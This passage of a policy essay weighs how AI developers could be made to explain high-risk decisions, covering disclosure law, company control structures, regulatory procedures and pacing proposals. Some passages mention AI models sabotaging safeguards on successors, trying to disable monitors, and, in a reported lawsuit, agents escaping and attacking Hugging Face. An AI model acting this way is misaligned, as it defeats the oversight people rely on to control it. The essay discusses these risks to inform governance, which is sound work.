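The same court recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Reporting future financial risk takes much more judgement than measuring a company's own emissions, but the ruling doesn't simply favour facts over judgements, because the blocked reports on indirect emissions also consist of figures.

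Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed question. Requiring an explanation is therefore safer than requiring a justification. For example, "This risk is acceptable" is an opinion, while "Our limit was three escapes in 1,000 tests, we found two, and our chief executive approved the model for that reason" describes what the company did and why.

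The SEC's failed rule requiring companies to disclose their reasons for share buybacks is a useful precedent. The court that threw it out still rejected the companies' free-speech objection under *Zauderer*, so a company's actual reason can count as a fact. A legislature could therefore require developers to publish the reasons they recorded when they made a decision. If the only recorded reason was that a rival was about to launch, the developer would have to say so.

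This approach is weakest for internal deployment. Bernal's argument depends on customers comparing products, and a model used only inside the company has no customers. A licence would be a stronger basis for the duty. Drug makers must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and American courts have long accepted this. If developers needed a licence for dangerous training runs, the government could refuse it to a company that failed to justify the run, instead of ordering the company to publish an opinion.

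The First Amendment binds only American governments. It doesn't stop a developer from giving its reasons voluntarily, or the European Union from requiring them.

### A summary, a file and an outside reader

A company can meet many of these objections by disclosing more to some audiences than to others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments see how a company trains its models and what runs it is planning. Governments, independent experts and other developers that share their own information would see its risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards. It isn't always clear which group a piece of information belongs in. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes the model a better product, so a company could have a commercial reason for disclosing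 it only to governments.

The public also needs an account, so a developer could publish a summary that states its decision, the standard it applied, its main evidence, the best argument against going ahead, and the kinds of material it has left out. It would give the complete file to a regulator or a parliamentary committee. An outside reader would then compare the two and tell the public whether the summary was fair, and the developer could not edit or block that verdict.

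In the hospital example, the summary might say that the monitors stopped the model in 97 of 100 tests, while the file would describe the three failures. The reader might write that the summary is accurate but omits that all three failures had the same cause, which the company hasn't fixed. People would then know that 97% was less reassuring than it sounded, without learning how to get past the monitors. The company also wouldn't have to criticise itself, because the reader would be giving an independent opinion.

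The file has to record the problems with a decision as well as the case for it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that people had followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". The paper recommends that organisations record how they traded one risk against another and why. An AI company's file should also contain objections from staff, which a tidy summary is most likely to omit.

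Whoever receives the file must be able to understand it, keep it safe and act on it. Kolt and colleagues warn that governments will need time and talented staff to develop these abilities. A committee of MPs can question and embarrass a company, but may be unable to protect a file from a foreign intelligence service. A regulator may guard secrets better but be more sympathetic to the industry.

The public would still have to trust that the file was complete, that the reader was competent and honest, and that the hidden passages were dangerous. Penalties for leaving things out and protection for whistleblowers would make cheating riskier. The regulator could also publish passages once they became harmless, such as details of a software flaw after hospitals had installed the repair, but it might have to keep the recipe for a virus secret forever. O'Neill points out that no system of checks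 removes the need for trust, because whoever does the checking must also be checked.

But nobody should have to take a developer's standard for acceptable risk on trust. If a developer is willing to accept a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe, it could publish that number without helping attackers or revealing much to rivals.

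## Whether any of the three could hold AI company leaders answerable

A British minister who gives MPs a bad enough answer can lose office. The head of an AI company can also be removed, but only by a handful of people who don't have to explain themselves to the public.

### Who can remove the leaders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, divides control between a trust and the seven co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove most of the directors. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the remaining board seats, so they can outvote all the public shareholders combined on those matters. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas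 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the special share lapses only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

The directors could dismiss Amodei, so the trust could in principle install a board that would. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. The trust agreement wasn't public in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and the trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

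As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Those people seem to include the nurse in Leeds, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over this duty. Some of the largest shareholders also gain when Anthropic grows faster. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies the company with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November.

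At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation controls the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Most of the people who have to protect the charity's mission therefore also have to look after investors. California's attorney general spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to restructure and won a commitment to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

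Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that a safety committee has the final say on OpenAI's releases. Its members include the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote when he joined in September that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That makes him an unusually independent voice. But the committee's power over releases may not cover a model that only staff will use.

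In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they might have kept more support if they had explained why they used it. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board is unlikely even to try to remove him.

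### One decision, three procedures

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and, with no plans to release it, wants it to do most of the company's AI research from April. The model might sabotage the safeguards on its successors or speed up research so much that the staff no longer understand what they are building. The company's leaders still have strong reasons to go ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its business depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

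In California today, the developer would have to give state officials a confidential summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It wouldn't have to take public comments, write an impact statement or tell a parliament. The table therefore assumes that a legislature has extended the first two procedures to AI companies, while a committee of MPs keeps its current powers.

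| | Notice-and-comment | Impact statement | Parliamentary questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A change to the company's rules on research by AI | A request for permission to use the model this way | MPs' interest, if they hear about the plan |
| Who must speak? | The company, in writing | The company, then a public authority, in writing | Whoever the company sends, if it sends anyone |
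| Before or after? | Before, with at least 60 to 90 days' delay | Before, with up to two years' delay, or perhaps two months for a short supplement | Usually after, with about eight weeks from invitation to report |
| Must anyone answer objections? | Yes, if they are significant | Yes, though the authority may answer for the company | No, but MPs can repeat the question |
| Who judges? | A regulator, then a court | The authority, then a court | MPs, the press and voters |
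| What follows from a bad answer? | The old rule stays in force | Refusal under a law like California's, or a rewritten document under a law like NEPA | Bad publicity |

Notice-and-comment would work only if the company had a rule to change. If its safety framework said that no model may do more than half of the research, the company would have to publish its proposal to lift the limit, along with the evidence. A rival, a former employee or METR could then object. A comment period of 30 to 60 days and a 30-day wait would take 60 to 90 days in total, plus the time needed to answer the comments. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in those 60 to 90 days as it once did in four to six months. But if the framework left each case to the chief executive, the company could use the model for more than half of the research without proposing anything.

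An impact statement fits the decision better because it concerns one project. The company would have to compare its plan with giving the model a quarter of the research, keeping the older model, or waiting for better monitors. The company might also forecast how often the model would try to disable a monitor and how much of the model's work people would still check. A two-year review would outlast the model, so only a short supplement to an earlier statement would be practical. A law modeled on NEPA would let the company go ahead despite a grave forecast, while one modeled on California's might not.

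A committee of MPs could ask the best follow-up questions, but it might never learn there was anything to ask about. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A decision to use a model internally is even easier to keep quiet. Even if the committee worked as fast as Byrne's did in the autumn, the new model could have done much of the work on its successor before the MPs reported.

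### What the procedures borrow from the state

Each procedure gets its force from something the state supplies. Agencies answer comments because a court can strike down their rules. Without a court, a comment process becomes a survey like the one OpenAI ran on its Model Spec. The company that wanted a ski resort at Sandy Butte had to wait for an impact statement because it needed a permit. If no permit is needed, the impact statement becomes a company's own risk report. Ministers come to Parliament because they can lose their office, but someone called to testify who doesn't face that risk can send a policy executive instead.

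There is still a record that other people can use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The assurances help the state argue that OpenAI misled people.

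Companies may also learn from the lawsuit to give fewer assurances, which is one reason not to rely on voluntary statements. The lawsuit came after an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The court can still order OpenAI to change its practices, but it can't undo the break-in.

### A regulator that can refuse

A legislature could combine the three procedures, using each for what it does best. A regulator would use notice-and-comment to set the general limits, such as how much research a model may do before people must approve more. The company would file a short statement for each major decision, giving forecasts, alternatives and its reason for accepting the remaining risk. The regulator could refuse permission. Legislators would then question both the official who approved the plan and the executive who signed it.

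Amodei has proposed several parts of such a law. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) and said that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. The November essay goes further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the essay's first principle would make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. The second would require independent testing and let the government block training and internal use as well as releases. The third would place evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees.

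The other two principles concern speed. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and the law would moderate how fast the whole industry advances. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Amodei wants the wait to keep AI from improving itself out of control, but it would also leave time for questions. The company could publish its reasons on the day the wait begins and take objections for 30 days, and the regulator could publish its decision before the wait ends. Explaining the decision would then add no further delay. The law would need to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. For a model that will do most of a company's research, a missed deadline should count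 as a refusal, though the regulator would then need enough staff to avoid blocking models just because it fell behind.

A law based on Amodei's principles should also require the company to explain publicly why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise a risk assessment could contain only test results.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block models. He doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature, but he would still rather let the government make those calls than trust companies to weigh risks and benefits in the public's interest.

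His colleague Alek Westover is more pessimistic. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". If Westover is right about the science, an honest regulator should refuse permission. But a regulator might accept a weak argument if refusing would cost a company billions of dollars.

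Publishing the argument would help a little, because critics could show how weak it was. Another remedy is to leave less to judgement. Lifland's group favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because officials could measure computing power more easily than a model's honesty. Someone would still have to choose and defend the cap, but notice-and-comment would suit that decision well because a cap is a general rule.

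Such a law may be some way off. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. States could act in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm.

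### Whether company leaders should set the terms

It is odd to take the rules for AI companies from the head of one. Karpf (2026) made this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, after Amodei's first essay. Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people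 invested in the company. Karpf also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR has done better in some ways than one would expect from Karpf's argument. It took no payment for its November assessment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its early warning threshold. But Anthropic didn't have to act on the disagreement, and it decided what to redact, so Karpf's main point still holds.

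Karpf also wrote that Amodei believes the AI industry can effectively regulate itself. This no longer fits what Amodei says. The November essay warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger everyone. The essay also proposes a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, which would burden Anthropic, though it would burden rivals just as much.

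A legislature need not reject a good idea because a chief executive proposed it, but it shouldn't let the company write the definitions. A waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities" might not constrain any company if each could decide what counts as significant. Under notice-and-comment, Anthropic could argue publicly for its preferred definition, and Karpf could argue against it.

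### People abroad and a citizens' assembly

An American regulator might satisfy Americans and still leave out the farmer in Malawi. The farmer could comment on a US agency's proposal, if news of it reached Malawi in time, but would find it very hard to persuade an American court to hear a case about a feared catastrophe. The nurse in Leeds has an MP who can ask questions but can't make a Californian company answer them.

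Countries have partly solved this problem for other cross-border dangers. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a European country that plans a nuclear plant must notify any neighbouring country the plant could seriously affect and give that country's citizens the same chance to comment as its own citizens, but the neighbour cannot veto the plant. A similar treaty for frontier AI would have to treat almost every country as a neighbour, and the United States never ratified the Espoo Convention.

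In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather share the stag, so hunters will leave only if they doubt that the others will stay. Similarly, Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but each fears that the others won't slow down.

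If so, they need assurance more than coercion. Someone all sides trust has to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, couldn't reassure a rival company, let alone the Chinese government. But the analogy depends on what the players want. A government that thinks winning the race would be worth more than a safe draw will keep racing even if it trusts everyone else to slow down.

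Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery. If an assembly drew 1,000 people evenly from the world's population, two or three would come from Malawi. The members could hear experts and critics for several weeks, then state what chance of catastrophe they would accept, and in return for what. That would be a good way to fill the first of the ten gaps the British committee found, the lack of any agreed standard of acceptable risk. But the assembly couldn't reconvene for every new model.

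A global assembly would also have no power to make a company appear before it or to stop one that ignored it. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion helped change the constitution in 2018 because the government put the question to a referendum. A global assembly has no government to act on its recommendations, so at least a few states would have to promise to adopt its standard or explain publicly why they hadn't.

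### Delay, small firms and reckless rivals

A developer could reply that these procedures would make people less safe. Suppose the new model is much better than its predecessor at detecting deception in other models. While the company waits for permission, its staff must study their existing models with a worse tool. Engineers who could be repairing a monitor answer comments instead, and the danger that worries the public lasts longer.

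This is a strong argument against stopping all use of the model, but Amodei's wait would cover only work that makes future models more capable. Anthropic's 14-day version has the same limit, so its staff can use a new model for safety research immediately. The line between the two kinds of research isn't sharp, so the regulator would need to see what tasks the company had given the model.

The wait would also delay research by less than it might seem, because the company could keep using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait after each new frontier model would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90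 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He used the same group's modelling, so the two estimates don't independently confirm each other, and he calls his own highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a 60-day procedure would be a small burden, but the delay alone wouldn't give much extra time for safety work. A two-year review for every model would be a far greater burden, and the developer's objection to it succeeds.

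Small companies have a different complaint. A $5 million filing, for example, would take a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year, but only 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion. Large companies can also afford the lawyers who shape the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest applying the law to companies according to what they spend each year on AI research or computing. They estimated that only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, so a spending threshold could exempt nearly everyone else.

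Their approach would also close a loophole in the hypothetical case. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a company could use a covered model to invent a more efficient design and then train a successor that falls below the threshold. A law that covers the company would still apply to the successor. But a small firm might eventually use the same design to build something just as powerful, so the regulator would need a way to cover an unusually dangerous company however little it spends.

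The hardest objection is that if only careful developers have to stop and explain themselves, less careful ones may overtake them, leaving the public in greater danger than before. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Within one country, a law that binds every frontier developer largely answers this, but it doesn't bind developers in China. Amodei would try to hold them back by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have less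 capable American models to distil and worse methods to steal.

These replies work for a delay of a few months but are much weaker for a delay of several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. A regulator that could refuse permission indefinitely would face this problem as soon as it used that power on an important model.

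A company can state its reasons without giving up months of its lead. If the developer is letting the new model do most of its research because it fears a Chinese rival, it can say so before April and give its evidence of how close the rival is. Officials who know more about the rival could then check whether the fear is justified.
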